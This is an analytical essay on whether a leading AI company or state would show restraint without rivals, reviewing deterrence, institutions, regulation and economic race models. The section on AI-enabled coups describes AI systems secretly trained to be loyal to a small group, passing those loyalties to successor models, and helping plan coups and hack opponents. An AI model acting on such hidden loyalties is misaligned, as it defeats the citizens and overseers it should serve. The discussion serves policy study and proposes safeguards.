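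Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, raise a different objection. A country that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and a country that ignores the threat and suffers sabotage loses little more, so it has little reason to give in. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage, and the cost of protecting against it, would slow even a determined government. This may be true, but a government slowed by sabotage hasn't chosen to hold back, so the reply supports MAIM more as a way to stop a leader than as a way to make one show restraint.

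MAIM also conflicts with Amodei's plan to protect a lead through better security, and a government can't fully pursue both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to spy on or hack, rivals would be left with threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want the United States to forgo the strongest cybersecurity and build its data centres far from cities.

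Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American development by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one researcher's guesses, but 25% seems too low to rely on, even for someone who takes the idea seriously.

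### One project or several

A government might end competition among its domestic AI developers by merging them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if the United States and its allies combined their AGI efforts in one project. Western developers would stop racing each other, but Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because governments could regulate several companies and competition sometimes encourages companies to publish safety research or inspect each other's products.

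A single project would have much more power than any one company has today. Few people outside it would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing or a commercial reason to expose it. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, more widely and at lower prices, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would probably also work more closely with the government, combining two centres of power that might otherwise have opposed each other.

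Forethought worries that having only one leading AI project would make a coup easier. Someone could secretly train the project's AI to be loyal to a small group, and no other developer would have a comparable system to resist them with. A foreign rival might do little to help. China could threaten to retaliate if the United States attacked it, but would be much less able to stop an American president from using AI against Americans. For people inside the leading country, losing a domestic competitor may therefore be more dangerous than losing a foreign one.

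A single project could have rules that limit its power, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or restricting what it can do with its money. But Forethought notes that these limits would depend on policy. A government can repeal a rule, whereas a company with competitors may lose customers if it treats them badly. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it describes the question as very uncertain.

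The effect on China is one reason for the uncertainty. A merger that combined the West's computing power might extend the American lead and leave more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to slow down later.

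Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leans towards a different kind of central project, though it also warns about concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a temporary coalition of democracies with fixed votes for each member. Countries outside it would share the benefits and receive credible promises that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. The members could restrain each other even if no outside competitor remained. But outsiders would still face the problem Patell and Guest describe, because they would have to believe a promise they might soon be unable to enforce.

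Bauschard fears that an overwhelming American lead would provoke China. He also asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. In his view, a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing a cyberattack that the victim can't detect or repair.

That is also when the other side would have the most reason to act. China might strike first, as Bauschard fears, or it might offer a deal. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably agree to limit its own. Mateusz adds that, as of early 2025, the Chinese government seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in dominating the world with it. If that was right, an American bid for dominance could have prompted the Chinese bid it was meant to defeat.

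Bauschard finds another contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns in his discussion of safety that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that governments will still be firmly in charge of it. Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States to control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and nuclear weapons irrelevant.

### When the check is itself a danger

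A rival that can restrain the leader can also start a war. Delaney's estimates imply a chance of about 17% that China will carry out serious attacks and the United States won't back down. That needn't mean nuclear war, but it is a large risk to accept for a system of deterrence that works only about a quarter of the time. A second country racing towards superintelligence could also lose control of its own AI, and the resulting disaster would harm other countries too.

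Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They say countries would be tempted to attack each other's AI projects even if nobody had named the practice, so clear threats and inspections could make things safer. This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race. It is a less convincing argument for having a rival at all, because without a rival there would be no race.

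A better answer from supporters of rivalry is that a country can restrain the leader without racing it. China could keep its nuclear deterrent and sell slightly older models to countries that disliked American terms, without trying to build superintelligence first. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the situation stable, even when this made it less able to win a war. Such choices can reduce the danger but can't remove it, since the missiles that deter an attack could also be used to start a war.

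Companies can check each other at less risk than states can. A customer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic doesn't threaten anyone's survival, though fear of losing that customer may lead OpenAI to release its next model too soon. Keeping several AI companies in business is therefore easier to defend than keeping two hostile states evenly matched.

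## The view that restraint comes from inside

A company or government that loses its rival gains freedom, and the people inside it decide how to use that freedom. Those who stress internal restraint think the decision depends mostly on laws, institutions and motives that existed before the rival fell behind. They can accept that a lead gives a company time for safety tests, and that a weak country can't punish a superpower, but they don't think either fact determines what the leader will do.

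### A victor that binds itself

In *After Victory*, the American political scientist Ikenberry (2000) studied what states do when winning a major war leaves them far stronger than everyone else. The victor can dominate the others or withdraw and leave them to their disputes. Ikenberry was most interested in a less obvious choice, in which the victor sets up rules and organisations that limit its own power, and other states accept its leadership in return.

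A victor might restrain itself out of self-interest. Its advantage is unlikely to last, so it may gain more from an order that still favours it in fifty years than from winning every dispute now. Weaker states fear that the victor will bully or abandon them, and binding rules make both less likely. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which a party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winner can't use one victory to rule for ever.

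Waltz and Monteiro expected trouble when one state was much stronger than the rest. Ikenberry thinks a large gap can make self-restraint easier, because the victor can do without some short-term gains and weaker states especially want its promises in writing. He expects such bargains to work best among democracies, where outsiders can see how the leading state makes decisions and try to influence them. In 1815 a proposed security guarantee failed mainly because the undemocratic governments involved couldn't make binding commitments.

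Ikenberry's main example is the United States after the Second World War. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan. He argues that no state had ever emerged so dominant from such a big war, or tried so thoroughly to institutionalize its power. He admits that Americans wanted to tie other countries down while leaving themselves "as unencumbered as possible", but thinks the institutions limited the United States anyway.

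The 1945 settlement is an imperfect test of what a leader does without a rival. The Bretton Woods conference took place before the Cold War, but NATO was a response to the Soviet Union. Ikenberry accepts that the Cold War makes it hard to tell how much the institutions achieved on their own.

### Dropping the rules later

One objection is that a state powerful enough to write the rules can also break them. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that institutions could limit a dominant state's power. In his view, an institution is either a tool of the strong state or independent of it, and an independent one can't restrain the strong state.

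Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002). Robert Jervis agreed that institutions can't stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thought institutions could influence what leaders wanted, and what tools they had, long before that. For example, Germany has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO gave West Germany much of the security and status it might have sought from them. Even Mikhail Suslov, a Soviet ideologue, argued against invading Poland in 1981, saying that the Soviet Union had done too much work for peace to change its position.

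Schweller instead attributed American restraint to benign intentions, which he thought gave allies little reason to fear the United States. Henry Nau pointed out that this explanation also relies on the country's internal character. So the two sides disagreed about institutions, but neither thought that fear of a rival made the United States tolerable to its allies.

Schweller also proposed a test. If Jervis was right about habit and learning, states should break with their institutions less often over time, even if the leading state declines. Recent American behaviour suggests the opposite. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Summer Reading* quotes Ikenberry's later complaint that under George W. Bush "America rules the world but does not abide by the rules." *Can the Liberal Order Survive America’s Retreat?* (2026) describes a broader withdrawal under Donald Trump from United Nations bodies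 and agreements on climate and human rights.

In a February 2026 interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry himself said that the Trump administration was "actively trying to dismantle the system". He still expects most of the institutions to survive. A president can weaken NATO, for instance, but needs Congress's approval to leave it formally. However, Ikenberry thinks other countries will find American promises harder to trust, because they know that another president like Trump can be elected.

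This episode supports one part of the internal view. The United States abandoned rules it had written while China was a strong competitor, so the loss of a rival can't explain the change. Ikenberry blames domestic polarisation and a presidency that governs by executive order. Rivalry also played a part, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that other countries were using the old order against the United States. Still, the country became less restrained when different people took charge, although its constitution had not changed.

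In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a bargain for AI that resembles Ikenberry's. Democracies would form a coalition that shares chips and the benefits of AI among its members, rejects AI-powered repression, and welcomes any country prepared to meet its standards. The coalition would deny chips to adversaries. If the United States led it, the country would accept some limits in exchange for support.

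But in Ikenberry's account, the victor binds itself because it expects to grow weaker. A state that expected AI to keep it ahead forever would not have this reason to bind itself. Self-binding is therefore most plausible when the leader has a large advantage but doubts that it will last.

### What drives a company with no close rival

If Anthropic or OpenAI were two years ahead of everyone else, it would still want to earn more, so it would have a reason to sell its models widely and find new uses for them. Wanting revenue can also encourage caution, because customers might stop using a product that failed badly, but they are less likely to stop when nobody else sells anything as good.

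Investors mostly add to the pressure that revenue creates. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing its stock listing while claiming that it could eventually sell to a market worth $30 trillion. People who buy shares on that basis want growth and won't be satisfied with a secure position in today's market. Karpf believes that Amodei's worries about AI are genuine, but says that they come second to his commercial ambitions because he isn't "worried enough to delay going public". Alberto replies to this kind of criticism that someone who has to satisfy investors can still care about other things. That is true, but Karpf's complaint is that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first when they conflict with his worries about AI.

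Staff can make a company more or less restrained. Many researchers joined these companies because they wanted to build the most capable AI, and they may still want to after competitors are gone. Others worry about what they are building. Alberto credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with helping to bring safety concerns into the mainstream in September 2026. But if the company had no serious competitor, unhappy researchers would have fewer good places to go, and managers might take their threats to leave less seriously.

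Developers who believe in AI's benefits have a strong reason to hurry even without a competitor. Amodei expects AI to help find treatments for diseases that have never had one. He wants drug regulators, who typically take seven or eight years to approve a new medicine, to prepare for many more of them. An executive who thinks people die because of each month of delay may feel that testing for another three months is cruel. The same executive may also believe that the next model could be catastrophic, which is a reason to slow down.

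Liability gives AI companies a reason to be careful even without competition, since an injured person can sue a monopolist, but it depends on courts and regulators being willing to act. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. A bad reputation can also turn voters and politicians against a company, even if its customers have no alternative.

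Companies can also set up institutions to restrain themselves. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission, and Amodei thinks the industry should go further because neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted with full control of AI. Karpf doubts that voluntary oversight works. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because governments insist on them. He expects Anthropic's embedded evaluators would soon apply to join the company if they earned far less than the staff beside them. If they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in Anthropic's success.

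Money, ambition and belief in the technology would probably keep an unchallenged company moving quickly. The pressures towards caution are real, but several depend on outsiders who can punish the company for its mistakes.

### Why a monopolist may be in less of a hurry

There is one economic reason to expect such a company to slow down. In *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the American economist Kenneth Arrow found that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from the same invention because the monopolist is already making a profit.

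Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year from its current product and would earn 100 from a new one that replaced it. The monopolist would gain 40 by launching the new product, while a newcomer that earns nothing today would gain 100. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. If the new product cost 50 a year to develop, only the newcomer would develop it.

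If a close rival is about to launch the product and take the whole market, the established company has to compare earning 100 with earning nothing, so launching first is worth 100 a year to it. If the rival drops out, launching is worth only 40 again, and a year of extra testing costs the company 40 instead of 100. If it expects the tests to save it 70 in lawsuits and lost business, it will run them once the rival is gone, but not before. On this reasoning, a leader without rivals will develop and release new products more slowly.

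Several things weaken this prediction for AI. Arrow assumed that the monopolist was safe from newcomers, and he regarded a company that was only temporarily ahead as closer to a competitive one. He was also writing about inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the result can reverse for new products. Under its assumptions, a company that already sells the old product has a stronger incentive than a newcomer to add a new one if the new one is better, and AI companies usually expect their next model to be better.

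The replacement effect also matters less as the profit from the new product grows. If the product would earn 1,000 instead of 100, the monopolist would gain 940 and the newcomer 1,000, so their incentives would be almost the same. A company that hopes to sell to a $30 trillion market is unlikely to delay a product to protect some of its current sales. The effect is therefore probably weakest for the AI systems that people worry about most.

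Arrow's argument doesn't cover misuse, because it compares the profits from having a new product with the profits from not having it. A government that already has a powerful model gives up no existing profit by using it to spy on its citizens, and a company gives up none by using it to manipulate customers, so the replacement effect gives neither a reason to hold back.

### Laws that apply whatever rivals do

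A law can require caution even when caution isn't profitable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the largest AI developers duties that would remain if every competitor disappeared. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they can't punish employees for reporting dangers.

However, the law leaves a lot to the companies. A developer writes its own plan and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons. SB 53 doesn't forbid a plan that makes safeguards depend on what competitors do. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

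New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

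Although these laws don't mention rivals, the politicians who write them think about rivals a great deal. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). European officials had argued that simpler rules would help the continent compete. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, in an executive order meant to protect America's dominance in AI. So a law can restrain a company whatever its competitors do, but competition can affect whether the law survives.

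Amodei now considers transparency laws too weak, though he supported SB 53 and RAISE. He wants independent experts to test powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and for the risk that people will lose control of the models. The government could then block a dangerous release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also warns, based on Anthropic's experience, that detailed rules can lead companies to spend most of their effort on requirements that turn out to matter little and to miss bigger risks the rules leave out.

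### When leaders no longer need people to obey

Laws restrain a leader only if enough people refuse to help break them. A president who wants to close the legislature needs soldiers to surround it and officials to keep working afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace these people and so remove one of the main obstacles to seizing power. This is the most serious problem for the view that restraint comes from inside, because a country could keep all its laws while its leaders no longer needed other people's help to break them.

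They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly build a military whose AI systems obeyed him personally. The secretly loyal AI that worries Forethought could pass its loyalties on to the next generation of models it helped to build. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents and design weapons.

People are an imperfect safeguard, since soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders. An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders might restrain a leader better than conscripts who obey out of fear. Amodei hopes that AI could eventually give people stronger guarantees of liberty than they have ever had. Whether AI weakens or strengthens internal restraint depends on who decides what it will refuse to do, and on whether anyone else can check.

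Davidson and his colleagues want developers to let outsiders inspect their systems for secret loyalties and to train those systems to refuse to help with coups. Security would have to be good enough to stop even senior employees from secretly altering a model. They also want companies to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI from more than one supplier. Legislators would need their own technical experts to oversee all this.

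Amodei suggests some similar protections. A court or legal panel could have an off switch for autonomous weapons, and the law could ban their use within the country. Government agencies could no longer get around privacy rules by buying citizens' data in bulk. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own.

Some of these safeguards, such as a government buying from several suppliers, aren't possible if only one company makes capable AI, so part of a country's internal restraint may depend on competition at home.

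Davidson and his colleagues think that even powerful leaders have a reason to support such protections now, because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power later. This resembles Ikenberry's bargain, in which states accept limits on what a winner can do because they might lose. The reason weakens as one company or state pulls ahead, because its leaders can increasingly expect to benefit from having no limits.

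## What race models predict when one side pulls ahead

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of whether a developer becomes more careful as its lead grows, while the laws it faces, its owners and its beliefs stay the same. This comparison is rarely possible with real companies. The modeller writes down what each developer wants and can do, then looks for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no developer would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs. The results depend heavily on the motives the modeller assumes.

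### A lead weighed against the fear of losing

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to finish sooner by skimping on safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability plus (1 − s), and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

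If a team wins safely, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of winning safely. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its own safety until the laggard is indifferent between the two:

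s − Δ = (1 − e)s

This gives s = Δ/e. Safety can't go above 1, so the leader chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

If enmity is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. A lead of 0.4 cuts the risk to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 removes it. The leader uses its whole lead to be safer, as Amodei and Anthropic hope a leading country would.

The risk depends on the size of the lead relative to the laggard's enmity. A lead of 0.4 leaves a 50% risk when enmity is 0.8 and no risk when it is 0.4. If the laggard expects the winner to treat it decently, it has less reason to take risks, and the leader can be more careful. A government that frightens its rival may therefore need a larger lead to be equally safe.

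The model also assumes that speed is useful only for winning, so a team with no rival would choose perfect safety. It leaves out other motives that might keep an unchallenged company moving quickly, such as pressure from investors, ambition or hope for new medicines.

According to its abstract, *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other. The calculation above suggests why. Two teams that know they are level have a Δ of 0, so they cut safety to nothing. If they didn't know who was ahead, they would have less reason to cut it that much.

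### Waiting for safety research to catch up

In that model, each team chooses once and can't react to the other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than a company's top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what this research has made safe. Once it goes further, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk never falls as the company goes further still.

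When the companies race, both always go at top speed. In the pacing strategy, a company that is behind still races, but the leader advances a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then waits until either the research or its rival catches up. If the companies are level and not too far past the threshold, both pause until the research reaches them, then advance together at the speed of the research.

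So a leader that follows this strategy uses its lead to be cautious, and it may use up the whole lead, because the follower keeps advancing. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would mean a long period without growth while its existing models remained dangerous.

Whether companies race or pace depends on how progress affects their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate, λ, and compare it with two thresholds:

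(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

Below the lower threshold, constant racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing isn't. Between the two thresholds, both are equilibria. Above the higher threshold, permanent pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing isn't. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

The lower threshold is what each company gives up when both slow down together. It loses some growth, but its rival also makes less progress. A company that slows down while its rival races gives up more, and that larger loss is the higher threshold. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If g rises to 0.9 in the same example, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

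Between the thresholds, the outcome depends heavily on what each company expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, λ is 0.9 and one company is slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, both stay safe permanently. If the leader expects its rival to keep racing, slowing down until the rival catches up would earn it 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a leader that cares only about profit will race.

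Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a company can work on a model in secret for a fixed time before releasing it, its rival won't notice that it has stopped pacing until the model comes out. By then the company has built up a lasting lead. Pacing survives any delay before release when the danger is high, works only with a short enough delay when the danger is moderate, and fails however short the delay is when the danger is low. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would help, and Amodei's plan includes evaluators for the same purpose.

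This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model can use information only to see how close the race is. A company that can change speed later can also use it to reward a rival's restraint or respond to cheating.

The laggard takes greater risks in both models, and its reasons for doing so limit how cautious a leader can be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between countries to deploy a risky technology, in which a country can learn more by waiting. A laggard might gain little from waiting, because by the time it learned to use the technology safely, its rival could already have won.

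In the first model, whether a laggard should gamble depends partly on how much it values a safe defeat. Suppose the leader plans to be perfectly safe and is ahead by 0.4. The laggard can overtake it by accepting a 40% risk of disaster, which leaves a 60% chance of winning safely. It should take that risk if it values a safe defeat at 0.2, but let the leader win if it values one at 0.7.

### When the rival can no longer respond

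The companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* may hold back partly because each knows that speeding up would make the other speed up too. If one of them loses its chips and never improves again, its competitor has less to fear, but it also loses a reason to hold back.

The paper's formulas show how this could make the survivor less careful. In the example where α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, suppose the disaster rate is a constant 0.75 beyond the safety threshold and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3. Two evenly matched companies starting at the threshold could agree to hold back, because pacing together is worth 0.40 to each for every unit of current profit, while racing is worth 0.36. If one company has stopped for good, the other races, because racing is now worth 0.57 to it and pacing is worth 0.50.

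When both companies race, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress. The survivor keeps the whole gain, so only a greater danger would make it slow down. In this example, λ would have to be above 1 instead of 0.5.

This example gives some support to the view that rivals keep power in check, because it concerns how fast a leader builds AI as well as how it uses it. But two companies in the same position might also race each other. The example also assumes that each step forward raises profits by the same percentage forever. A monopolist whose profits were levelling off, or whose new products would mainly replace its own, would have less to gain from building quickly.

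The same economists had come closer to the opposite conclusion two months earlier. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can't start again once they stop. Danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so the danger ends when both have stopped. Together, the companies always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. In one example, better technology lowers costs and the companies compete over how much to sell. A company whose rival never improved would stop at 0.511 on the paper's scale of progress, while two active rivals could go as far as 0.588, about 15% further.

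The result relies on the assumption that a rival's progress never makes a company's own progress less valuable in percentage terms. It also depends on stopping being permanent, because a company that has stopped can't threaten to start again and so can't punish a rival that carries on. A rival helps to restrain the leader only if it would slow down in response to restraint and speed up in response to haste. A leader that loses such a rival may become less careful, while one that loses a rival that would have raced anyway may be able to slow down.

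Some executives say they would show restraint if their rivals did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he said "I think so". But the companies would need to know that their rivals had stopped. In the two-company model in *Racing to Ruin*, if this news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. When the companies only partly trust each other, somewhat faster news can also discourage early stopping. Each company loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither may want to stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when news travels faster still.

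### How much of the hurry comes from rivals

These models show which way a rival can push a leader, but not by how many months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the effect in months. It considers the period between an AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan uses these numbers as an illustration and doesn't claim to have estimated them.

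Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time, but it delays the laboratory's profits and reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them.

A laboratory in this model takes another month only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe. If N laboratories race, the hurdle is:

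Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's future value. The hurdle for three laboratories is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5.

The other 0.5 points come from the hazard externality, which is the catastrophe risk that a developer's speed imposes on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Each of the three laboratories considers only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest. If all three had to follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, the rule would reflect all of this danger, and no laboratory could win the prize by going faster.

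| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories race | 10.6 | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three laboratories race | 8.3 | 18 | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 5.0 | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 | 55 | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.25 | 69 | 6% |

Under the common rule, laboratories would almost stop making models more capable, spending 0.06% of their computing power on this work, compared with 50% when they race. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

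Removing the competition for the prize cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement the common rule achieves. But if each laboratory first had to count all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the competition after that would provide only 39% of the total improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because a laboratory that counts a third of the danger in effect gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed.

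The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the competition first achieves 69% of the improvement and removing it second achieves 20%. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains slightly more of the gap than the prize does.

### Fewer rivals, longer leads and a single laboratory

In the base case, going from three laboratories to two adds almost ten months and cuts the risk from 75% to 53%. Gan assumes here that each laboratory carries an equal share of a fixed total danger. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the remaining laboratories don't always slow down when one leaves, but the total risk still falls in every case he calculates.

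When a laboratory disappears from this model, its computing power disappears too, whereas a real company might sell its computers to a competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes a fixed amount of resources for the whole industry. According to Gan, it finds that dividing those resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Both papers therefore suggest that fewer rivals make developers less hasty, whether or not the survivors get the departed company's computers.

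A long lead has a weaker effect than the loss of every rival. Gan calculates that a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level. Because its odds are already good, another month's advantage is worth less to it. His equations imply that a one-year lead would lower its hurdle from 8.3% to about 7.0%. A two-year lead would lower it to about 4.6%, making the laboratory roughly as hasty as one of two level competitors. If countries behaved like the laboratories in this model, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would reduce the United States' haste but not eliminate it.

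Gan's game needs at least two laboratories, but setting N to 1 in his formula suggests what one would do alone. It would have no rival to take the prize from and nobody else to bear the danger. Only the discount rate would remain, so the laboratory would behave as if it were under the common rule and take 69 months. If each laboratory brings its own fixed danger, the hurdle for a single laboratory is 0.75% and the period lasts 55 months. In both cases, losing the last rival makes a much bigger difference than getting two years ahead.

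That is the most encouraging result for people who think rivalry is the main problem, but it depends on Gan's assumption that the laboratory is very patient, discounting future profits by only about 3% a year. If the owners discounted them by about a third each year, the same calculation implies that they would accept a 33% chance of catastrophe even with no competitor. Investors who want quick returns could therefore undo much of the benefit of losing a rival.

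The laboratory must also believe in the danger to slow down. If its leaders put the chance of catastrophe at full speed below about 4%, then under the equations they have no reason to spend less than half their computing power on stronger models. In surveys Gan mentions, the median AI researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of disaster. At those odds a patient monopolist would slow down, but someone who dismissed the danger, as President Trump seems to, would not.

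One laboratory can do much less if its rivals are still there. If it adopts the near-pause of the common rule while the other two remain unrestricted, they cut the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from applying the rule to everyone. This weakens the case for a company leading by example, though the model leaves out the pressure from staff and customers that Amodei relies on.

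Putting more effort into safety doesn't solve the problem either. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, those racing would also increase their work on capabilities, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, to slow the race.

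In one race model, laboratories would slow down without losing rivals or having a rule imposed on them if they all published every advance immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would affect everyone's danger equally, so all would choose the slow pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign competitors.

### How far to trust the numbers

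Gan set the strength of competition so that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on making stronger models, so it isn't surprising that competition matters a lot in his results. He acknowledges this, and the direction of the results mostly holds when he tests other assumptions. But if the period at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would lead the laboratories to spend half their computing power this way.

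He also gives each laboratory one research share for the whole period, so it can't sprint early and wait later, as the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* does, or change course when it sees a rival fall behind. The laboratories are identical, and he leaves out the money they earn from customers along the way. A real company losing money each month might find it much harder to wait 69 months, even without a rival.

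For a lead to improve safety, somebody must also know how to use the extra time to make AI safer, which isn't guaranteed. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having an existing one in use. If safety research made no progress, a slower laboratory would spend longer with dangerous systems. In that case, racing laboratories in his model would not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

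### Putting people in the race

The decision-makers in these models calculate perfectly and care only about their payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple race instead. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology.

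In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race, so nobody knew exactly when it would finish. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied.

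Players who won or tied risked losing all their earnings from the game, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't. Many people chose Unsafe even when they could face a 90% chance of losing everything.

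The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their opponents. In one of their main analyses, the odds that someone who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were almost twice as high if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one company's haste spreads to others.

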